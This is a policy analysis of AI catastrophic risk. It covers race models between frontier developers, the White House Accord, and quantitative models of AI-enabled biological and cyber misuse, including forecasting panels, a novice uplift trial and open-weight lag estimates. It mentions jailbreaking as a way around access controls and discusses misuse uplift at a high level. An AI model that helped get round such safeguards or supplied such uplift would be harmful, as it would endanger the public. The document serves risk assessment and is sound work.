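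Earlier judgements concerned the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Lifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how the risk of an existential catastrophe depends on when AGI arrives, and noted that no earlier survey seemed to have asked this. Lifland estimated the risk at 60 percent if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2030, and 50 percent if it arrives between 2040 and 2060. The forecasts listed on Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) fall more steeply, from 50 percent for arrival in the late 2020s to 16 percent for arrival between 2040 and 2059.

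These judgements are easier to compare as rates. The table converts each probability into a cumulative hazard and spreads the proportional fall evenly over the months between the two cases. Of these rates, only Gan's yield appears in the sources.

| Source | Extra time | Implied fall in hazard per extra month |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's fitted yield | One year at the start of takeoff | 8.3% |
| Greenblatt | Ten years under Plan A, compared with none under Plan E | 2.4% |
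| Metaculus | AGI around 2050 instead of the late 2020s | 0.5% |
| Lifland | AGI around 2050 instead of the late 2020s | 0.1% |

The highest rate is about 80 times the lowest. Much of the gap probably comes from when the extra months occur. Gan's extra months come when researchers can already study and use AI that fully automates coding, while most of those in the last two rows come before such systems exist. Lifland thought a later arrival would probably help technical work but might also leave less time to learn from powerful systems.

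The 2022 forecasts are also conditional on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2050, it presumably proved harder to build and perhaps came from different methods, so delaying it by law might not bring the same benefit.

To elicit an expert's view of the value of delay, an analyst should ask how much one extra month would change later hazard, in proportional terms, at three points: before AI fully automates coding, just after it does, and shortly before the takeoff period ends. For each point, the expert should also estimate the hazard from the systems that would remain in use during that month.

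## The number of developers and the pressure to race

Without a rule or regulator to set the pace, each frontier developer chooses its own, partly in response to its rivals. The worked example represented the pressure from rivals by the number of developers, with an invented exponent of 0.3.

The number of developers is easy to forecast, but it leaves out how far ahead the leader is and most of a developer's other reasons to hurry. A developer will cut more corners if the first to finish takes the whole market than if customers can switch later. The pressure also depends on whether the developer would notice a rival speeding up, and whether a catastrophe would hurt the developer that caused it more than everyone else. A policy can change any of these factors without changing the number of developers.

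The number of developers is also partly a result of the race. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, find that when the winner takes everything and teams have to invest in research, only the most competitive teams take part. A fall from six developers to three could therefore mean that the pressure eased, or that it drove three developers out.

### Racing to the Precipice

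*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple race that researchers often use as the starting point for later models. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

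A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 5, dropping every precaution helps a team only as much as raising its capability by a fifth of the possible range.

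Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

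s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if µ is at least en. With µ and e both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take greater risks. If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the probability of disaster is 80 percent, regardless of the number of rivals. Extra teams affect the risk in this case only because they tend to shrink the lead.

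The following probabilities of disaster come from putting illustrative values into the formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Greater enmity never makes the race safer. Having more teams usually makes it more dangerous, but makes it safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, as in the last two rows. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

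In every row, the risk is higher when teams have some information than when they have none. Full information, where teams know everything, can be safer or more dangerous than teams knowing only their own capability, depending on the other numbers. It is safer at µ = 1 and low enmity, but much more dangerous at µ = 5. The top two teams are often close together even when skill matters, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions.

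### Who bears the harm

In this model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which studies a promise by developers to share extreme profits, points out that this assumption treats all firms as equally affected. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race in which the risk falls only on developers that skip safety procedures, which gives them a reason of their own to slow down.

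A catastrophe would harm a company even if a rival caused it. If the company expects a rival to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, it faces the same possible loss whether or not it races, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this conclusion in a model of the race to AGI, where players deploy early however large the catastrophe would be. Telling developers that the danger is greater than they thought would not slow such a race, but it might well slow one in which restraint by one developer made a disaster less likely.

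### Three laboratories in Gan's model

Gan places three competing laboratories in the takeoff model of the previous section. Each gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety and chooses a fixed share to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys all three businesses. Otherwise, each keeps its business, all equal in value, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much as a business. Arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize. A laboratory one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance, compared with one third if all three arrive together.

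Each laboratory compares the hazard that another month of delay would remove with what the month would cost it. When all three make the same choice, they settle where

value of a month = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of laboratories, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. The prize's share of the industry's total value, π, is one half. The contest sensitivity, κ, is 0.075, so a one-month lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08. The right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, so a racing laboratory rejects any delay that would remove less hazard than that.

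Under a common rule, every laboratory must use the same research share, chosen to maximise their combined payoff. One of them wins the prize whatever the share, so the prize is no longer a reason to go faster. The combined payoff also includes the danger to all three businesses, whereas a racing laboratory considers only the danger to its own. Delay is then worthwhile as long as each month reduces the danger by at least 0.25 percent.

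| | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, with the prize's share of total value halved | 8% | About 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

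The 18 months are an input, because Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, and set κ to make that their best choice. The 69 months are a result, but they depend on some generous assumptions. Computing power keeps doubling every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold over the period. Without that growth, a laboratory that spends 0.06 percent on research would never finish. The model also assumes that safety research stays equally productive throughout and that there are no foreign rivals, and the rule ignores what customers lose by waiting. A government worried about foreign competition would probably find the version with a 12-month limit more relevant, and that version leaves the probability of catastrophe at 47 percent.

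These results also show that the number of developers alone determines little. Halving the prize's share while keeping three developers in the race lowers the risk slightly more than removing one of them. No single exponent describes the effect of the number of developers. Measured on the cumulative hazard, the exponent is about 1.5 between two developers and three, about 0.7 between three and four, and zero between four and five, because with four developers everyone is already racing at the limit.

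The figures for different numbers of laboratories assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on how many laboratories there are. Gan also tries a version in which each laboratory adds its own fixed hazard. In this version, a fourth laboratory slightly weakens the incentive to race, because the prize is a smaller part of the industry's value, but total risk still rises because a catastrophe can start in one more place. Anyone asking an expert about the number of developers should therefore specify whether to include the danger from an additional system or only its effect on the other developers' behaviour.

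### More safety spending and a faster race

The 25 percent safety requirement from the previous section lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent, but under a common rule with the same safety share, the probability is 4.1 percent. Most of that difference comes from speed, since the probability under the common rule is 5.8 percent even with the usual 5 percent safety share.

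The requirement achieves so little on its own partly because the laboratories respond to it. Better protection makes speed less dangerous, so they raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent and stop serving customers, which shortens the takeoff period to just under 16 months. If they had kept research at 50 percent, the equations would give a risk of about 46 percent, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit.

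That response is probably too strong, because Gan's laboratories earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so they lose nothing by abandoning them. Real companies need revenue to pay for chips. If they accelerated less, the risk would be between 46 and 53.6 percent.

### Where the calibration fails

If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50 percent research share the laboratories' best choice. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so finishing sooner avoids more exposure. With a nine-month takeoff period, a laboratory whose rivals put half their computing power into research would do better either by almost stopping or by racing at the limit. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period run from 9 to 18 months, so no value of κ works for a good part of the plausible range.

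Laboratories still race in these cases. If κ stays at 0.075, laboratories facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff period put 95 percent of their computing power into research, and the probability of catastrophe is 77 to 79 percent.

The fit also fails if the full-speed probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent. At 10 percent, a month of delay removes only 0.63 percent of hazard when research gets 50 percent of computing power. Given impatience and shared harm, a month of delay would have to remove 0.75 percent to be worthwhile, so the laboratories would put more than half their computing power into research even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger were 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates weren't conditional on a full-speed takeoff, and Gan argues that a conditional figure should be higher, but a reader who puts the conditional risk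 at 10 percent can't use this calibration.

Two further limits concern the safety technology. The fit fails if a 12-month pause would leave the risk above about 49 percent, not far above the AI Futures Project's guess of 40 percent. It also fails if more than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from having systems in use.

### Dividing the credit between two causes

Racing laboratories move faster than the common rule allows, which adds risk, for two reasons. They are competing for the prize, and each counts only the danger to its own business. Economists call the danger that falls on others an externality.

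Gan calculates how the probability of catastrophe changes when its causes are removed one at a time. Removing the contest, so that the prize no longer depends on speed, lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent. Making each laboratory count all the harm from its own research then lowers it to 6 percent. In this order, the contest appears to account for 63 of the 69 percentage points, or 91 percent of the reduction. In the opposite order, making laboratories count all the harm lowers the probability from 75 to 33 percent and removing the contest lowers it from 33 to 6, so the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction.

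| Risk at full speed | Contest's share if removed first | Contest's share if removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

The shares differ because the causes reinforce each other. A laboratory that counts one third of the harm it causes will accept three times as much total harm for any private gain, including a better chance at the prize. The 8.3 percent hurdle is 3 × (0.25 + 2.5). Removing the contest lowers it to 0.75 percent, removing the externality lowers it to 2.75 percent, and removing both lowers it to 0.25 percent. Either removal alone eliminates most of the hurdle, so whichever cause is removed first accounts for most of the reduction.

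The same problem arises when an analyst divides a policy's benefit among four channels, which can be introduced in 24 orders. In the worked example, higher safety investment lowered the risk by 2.4 points when introduced first and would lower it by 2.0 if introduced last. The difference is small because the risks were low and each channel changed the hazard only modestly.

The Shapley value, which averages over all orders, gives shares that add up to the whole, but it doesn't predict the effect of any particular policy. A government that only spread the prize among the developers would be removing the contest first, so the relevant figure is 63 points. If liability law had already made developers count all the harm they cause, the figure would be 27 points. An analyst should report the effect of each change from the situation in which it would occur, and treat statements such as "racing explains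 65 percent of the risk" as rough summaries.

### Does a more fragmented industry race harder?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it towards speed, which increases the risk. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

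The effect of restricting computing power also depends on the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it makes the arrival safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the danger at arrival in an industry of two or three developers and reduce it in an industry with many.

Gan agrees that fragmentation strengthens the incentive to race, but models it differently. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed stock of resources among developers, while each laboratory added in Gan's model brings its own computing power. An expert assessing the licence that drives out one of four developers would need to know what happens to that company's chips. If the other three buy them, total computing power stays the same and the fixed-stock model fits better.

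Other models predict different effects. An earlier paper by Polborn (2025) finds that the main danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes everyone less reckless. In this model, the most reckless player alone determines what level of activity can last, so how reckless the departing company is could matter more than how many remain. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can cause firms to deploy too early, but also that some may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Even the direction of the effect of the number of developers is therefore uncertain, and the range around an exponent of 0.3 should include negative values.

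### What rivals can see

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two developers that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant rate slower than the developers' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced developer stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both developers face a hazard that depends on how far past it the leader is. Each developer's profit rises with its own capability and falls as its rival's capability grows.

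If the hazard is low, the developers race, and no agreement to keep pace with the threshold can last. If it is high, pacing can last and unrestrained racing can't. At intermediate hazard levels, both are possible. In one example, two evenly matched developers would each get a payoff of 0.400 from pacing together and 0.345 from racing together. But a developer that slows down while its rival races gets only 0.340, so it races too. The outcome therefore depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

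Greater danger makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model because developers can avoid the disaster by slowing down together. This differs from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where a player that expects its rival to deploy regardless gains nothing from caution.

Pacing also depends on each developer being able to see whether the other has broken the arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh also model a case where a new model stays hidden for a fixed time before its developer deploys it. A cheating developer can race during that time and build a lead that its rival can never close. If the danger is intermediate, pacing lasts only when the delay is short enough. With their example's parameters and a constant hazard above the threshold, the longest delay that still allows pacing is 0.61 time units at a hazard of 0.9, and 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. The model isn't fitted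 to calendar time, so only the ratio between these delays is meaningful. Lowering the hazard by a third makes the longest tolerable delay about seven times shorter.

This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams are more dangerous when they know more about each other. In their model every team chooses only once, so a leader that sees a close rival can respond only by cutting its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can speed up when a rival does, and expecting this response discourages cheating. A policy that reveals developers' internal progress is therefore more likely to help if developers have time to respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff from METR, could shorten the time that progress stays hidden.

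Complete openness has an even stronger effect in Gan's model. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the American president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company is to have internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

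Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speeding up as before. A voluntary pledge on speed would not last either, for the same reason. Even if one of the three laboratories kept such a pledge and cut its research to the common-rule level, its rivals would slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the improvement from binding all three. If the prize were smaller, the rivals could respond to a little restraint by speeding up. In the University of Chicago's account of the other model, by contrast, a convincing commitment from one company leads its competitors to slow down.

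Defenders of the Accord can reply that audits can reduce risk without limiting speed. If audits led every laboratory to double its safety share to 10 percent, the risk in Gan's model would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent. With a 25 percent share, it would fall by 21 points instead of 7.5. An auditor might also find a dangerous system and persuade the company to withdraw it, which the model doesn't include. This is a fair reply, but the benefit depends on how much safety work the audits cause. The Accord sets no minimum for that work, and nobody has measured the Accord's effect.

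An expert estimating the Accord's effect by channel would probably enter no change in the number of developers and an increase in safety investment. The expert would also need an entry for speed, although the Accord doesn't mention it. Doubling the safety share would lead Gan's laboratories to raise research to 59 percent, which shortens the takeoff period by about a month. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress instead makes pacing easier to sustain, because a developer gives up less by staying at the threshold.

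The audits could also support pacing if they showed each company what its rivals were building. The Accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results, but the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If they also let auditors use those meetings to confirm each company's internal progress to the others, a company that secretly sped up would have less time to build a lead before its rivals found out. Gan notes that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, so the companies might need the government's permission to agree on a pace.

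## Access to dangerous capabilities

Racing affects how soon developers build dangerous systems, but the risk of misuse also depends on who else can use them. The worked example assumed that access falls by 30 percent and that the misuse hazard is proportional to access. To justify a figure like that, an analyst has to say whose access falls and which part of an attack becomes harder.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break misuse into four factors: the number of actors who might attempt an attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success. For catastrophes, the last factor can be the probability that a success is large enough to count:

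annual misuse hazard = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × chance that a success is catastrophic.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 capable groups each make 0.05 attempts a year. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and each success has a 3 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe, the hazard is 200 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.003, or 0.3 percent a year. If an AI model doubled both the number of capable groups and the chance of success, the hazard would rise to 1.2 percent a year.

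That probably overstates the rise, because groups that become capable only with a model's help are likely to be less skilled. If the original 200 succeed 2 percent of the time and the newcomers only 0.4 percent, the hazard is 0.72 percent. Experts should therefore estimate the two success rates separately.

Policies act on different factors, and different events can undo them.

| Policy | What it mainly changes | What can undo it |
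|---|---|---|
| Release rules, which decide whether anyone may download a model | Number of capable actors | Another developer's release of an equally capable model |
| Access controls, such as identity checks, refusals and monitoring | Number of capable actors, and attempts by people who fear detection | Jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into giving forbidden help |
| Security for model weights | Number of capable actors | One successful theft |
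| External safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or repairing vulnerable software | Chance of success and scale of harm | Suppliers and operators that don't take part |

The first three policies depend on each other. If access controls would halve the number of capable actors, but there is a 30 percent chance that thieves steal the model and immediately publish it, the average reduction is 35 percent. External safeguards keep working after a theft. According to *Silicon meets DNA* (Hindustan Times, 2026), RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough and recommends combining restricted access, screening of precursors, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response.

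### A panel's estimates for biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the closest thing to a complete channel estimate for misuse. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the institute's summary, 59 percent of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 percent had a doctorate.

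The participants first gave an unconditional estimate of the risk. They then estimated it in 13 scenarios in which AI models had reached a specified capability by early 2026, and for some of these they also estimated it with safeguards in place.

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
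| AI enables half of non-experts to produce a known virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalist forecasters gave similar answers about the effect of capabilities. In the last scenario, developers must keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaking, and major economies require DNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. Together, these measures lower the estimate by 0.85 percentage points, which is 68 percent of the risk in that scenario and 89 percent of the increase over the unconditional estimate.

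Unlike the "pragmatic mitigations" in the MIT study, these measures are specific enough that the experts probably imagined much the same policy. The study also assigns a value to the capability and a probability to the outcome. The experts assumed the measures were already in force, so an analyst evaluating a real bill would still need to estimate how many companies and suppliers would comply.

Estimating how much a capability raises the risk of an epidemic still depends on judgement. The rise in the median estimate from 0.3 to 1.25 percent combines assumptions about how many people would try to cause an epidemic, how often they would try, and how far an outbreak would spread. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research on this question, found that existing studies are at an early stage and often speculative, and there has been no epidemic of this kind to check the estimates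 against.

One of the conditions was that AI match the virologists. The median participant expected this only after 2030, but Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the panel's answers imply that the risk for 2028 is now about 1.5 percent.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a second panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after o3 passed the test. This panel's median for 2028 was much lower, at 0.3 percent, even though its question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The two panels had different members, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that forecasters expected the test result to matter more than it did once it had happened, and that the fivefold increase is unreliable as a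 fixed multiplier.

### SaferAI's method

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a method by Murray and colleagues that estimates the four factors separately. The method starts with scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a kind of attack. Its categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) narrows these to nine, ranging from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states.

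For each scenario, the team first used incident reports and historical rates to estimate the factors in a world where attackers get no useful help from AI. An outside specialist then reviewed the figures. To test this review, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three.

The next step ties each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI models. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. The experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimated the factor's value if attackers had full access to a model that could reliably solve that task but none harder. These estimates form a curve relating benchmark performance to the factor, so when a new model appears, an analyst can read off a new value without reconvening the experts.

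This takes a lot of work. One scenario had ten factors, so each expert had to provide 50 estimates, each with a range and a rationale. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who accepted covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five invented experts.

A Bayesian network then combines the factors. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so the network multiplies the probability of each step given success in the one before. Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo sampling to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the result. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, calculates the annual damage, and repeats this many times. Each round uses only one expert's values because mixing one expert's number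 of attackers with another's success rate could produce a combination that neither believes.

With the best AI models of October 2025, expected damage exceeded the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing by hobbyists rose most. Those models solved 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench. A hypothetical model that solved everything in both would raise the damage further. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Murray and colleagues divided the increase among the factors using Shapley values on a logarithmic scale. Because the factors multiply, each one's share then doesn't depend on the order in which the analyst introduces them. This avoids the problem with dividing credit between Gan's two causes of racing.

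In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. Claude reasoned that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Claude also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. That alone lowers the average, so at least part of the apparent reduction comes from the method.

Claude and human experts both made estimates for the ransomware scenario for small companies. Claude's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total damage than Claude's did, in places more than ten times as large. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. Murray and colleagues call all the results illustrative and advise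 against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The cyber models assume that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI, so they also need an extra factor before they can evaluate a policy on access. Suppose full access multiplies damage by U, and a is the share of attackers who have it. Damage is then 1 + a(U − 1) times the baseline. If U is 3 and a rule cuts the share from 80 to 30 percent, damage falls from 2.6 to 1.6 times the baseline, a reduction of 38 percent. If U is only 1.2, the same rule reduces damage by 9 percent. Some attacks would happen without AI, so damage is never proportional to access, although the worked example assumed it was.

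Two other simplifications matter more for catastrophes than for ordinary crime. The models assume the number of attackers stays the same when the chance of success rises, although better odds would presumably attract more of them. They also estimate average annual losses in dollars, and Murray and colleagues say that rare, extreme losses need separate models. An analyst can use the structure of these models to estimate the risk of catastrophic misuse, but can't reuse their figures.

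### A laboratory trial of one factor

Researchers can test the chance of success more directly than the other factors by watching people try. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other half had only the internet.

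Four of the 77 participants with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), a difference that is not statistically significant. Participants with models did have higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, which is some sign of a benefit. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

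Parry and colleagues had asked their panel to predict the results. The median forecasts were a success rate of 27 percent with models and 12 percent without. Virologists expected 40 and 30 percent, while superforecasters were the most accurate, with forecasts of 16 and 8 percent.

An analyst who had used the panel's forecasts in a misuse model could now replace the novices' success rate and keep the other factors unchanged. The trial provides much stronger evidence about the success rate than about how much AI improves it. It makes a 27 percent success rate with mid-2025 models very implausible. But the panel's forecasts also implied that models would multiply success by 2.25, and the trial can't rule that out, because the interval for the pooled estimate on the core sequence runs from 0.69 to 2.35.

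Of the 65 panelists who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. It may have fallen so little because the question concerned 2028, when much better models will be available.

The panel also considered hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial in 2026. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with models and 5 percent without, the panel's median estimate of the risk was 0.7 percent. The median was 1.3 percent if half of the novices succeeded and 0.3 percent if only 5 percent did. These medians imply that the risk is proportional to the novices' success rate raised to a power of about 0.5 to 0.6. With an exponent of 0.5, a policy that cut their success rate by 30 percent would reduce the risk by 16 percent. The reduction is smaller than 30 percent perhaps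 because the panel's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which don't depend on what novices can do.

### Why the trial doesn't settle the effect of 2026 models

With only nine completions in total, the trial would have had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40 percent with models and 19 percent without, but the tasks were far harder than they had expected.

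*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the participants' transcripts by RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models advise more accurately. Better models can remove the obstacle of bad advice, though they may do little about a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from hands-on practice, which many people had assumed was what held novices back.

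Results on digital tasks suggest a larger benefit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that novices with models scored 28 percent on the virology test, above the experts' 22 percent, while the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent on their own. The novices evidently got much less from the models than the models could provide.

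The trial also tested models as advisers to people who did the laboratory work by hand. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out biological tasks with software tools, leading models matched or exceeded human experts. One OpenAI model also wrote and ran a working protocol for assembling DNA on a laboratory robot. Hong and colleagues warn against applying their results to such tools or treating those results as a worst case for frontier AI.

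Other evidence is less worrying. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how much its Beam model and an existing model, Kimi K3, help novices plan biological work, and concludes that neither helps materially. However, the sample was small, one participant was a significant outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Parry and colleagues' panel expected a repeat of the trial to have a success rate with models of only 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. The trial also supplied the materials and a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain. For 2026 models, an analyst should probably keep the low success rate without AI and use a wide range for the multiplier, extending well above 2.6.

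### How long restrictions last

A developer can refuse dangerous requests, monitor users and ban some of them, but these controls matter less once anyone can download an equally capable model. Users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and the developer can't recall the copies.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed models in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month estimate comes from longer simulated attacks on networks, which UK AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. For open-weight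 models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The lag may not stay this short. UK AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later test by UK AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 beat the previous open-weight leader but remained far behind the best American models. The lag for biological capabilities could also be quite different, since UK AISI measured only cyber skills.

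To illustrate how much such a delay could reduce risk, suppose a new capability carries a misuse hazard of 0.1 percent a month while companies control access to it, and 0.4 percent a month once anyone can download it. The table shows the cumulative hazard over the first two years.

| Case | Cumulative hazard | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Open release at once | 0.096 | – |
| Open release after 4 months | 0.084 | 12.5% |
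| Open release after 7 months | 0.075 | 22% |
| Open release after 7 months, and defenders halve the later hazard | 0.041 | 57% |

A seven-month delay by itself would reduce the cumulative hazard over five years by only 9 percent. Most of the possible benefit comes from what defenders do with the time, such as using the closed model to find and repair vulnerable software before attackers have an equivalent. An expert who estimates the length of the delay should therefore also estimate how much protection defenders will add during it.

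Open release can also increase the number of attempts, because open-weight models are often cheaper to run. UK AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model was less capable at these attacks.

A national ban on open release would have less effect than the table suggests if foreign developers could still publish. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are both Chinese, so an American ban wouldn't have stopped either release. It would delay access only by the lead that American open-weight models would otherwise have had over foreign ones. Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3 follows the same logic, since releasing Beam adds danger only if it helps attackers more than a model they can already download.

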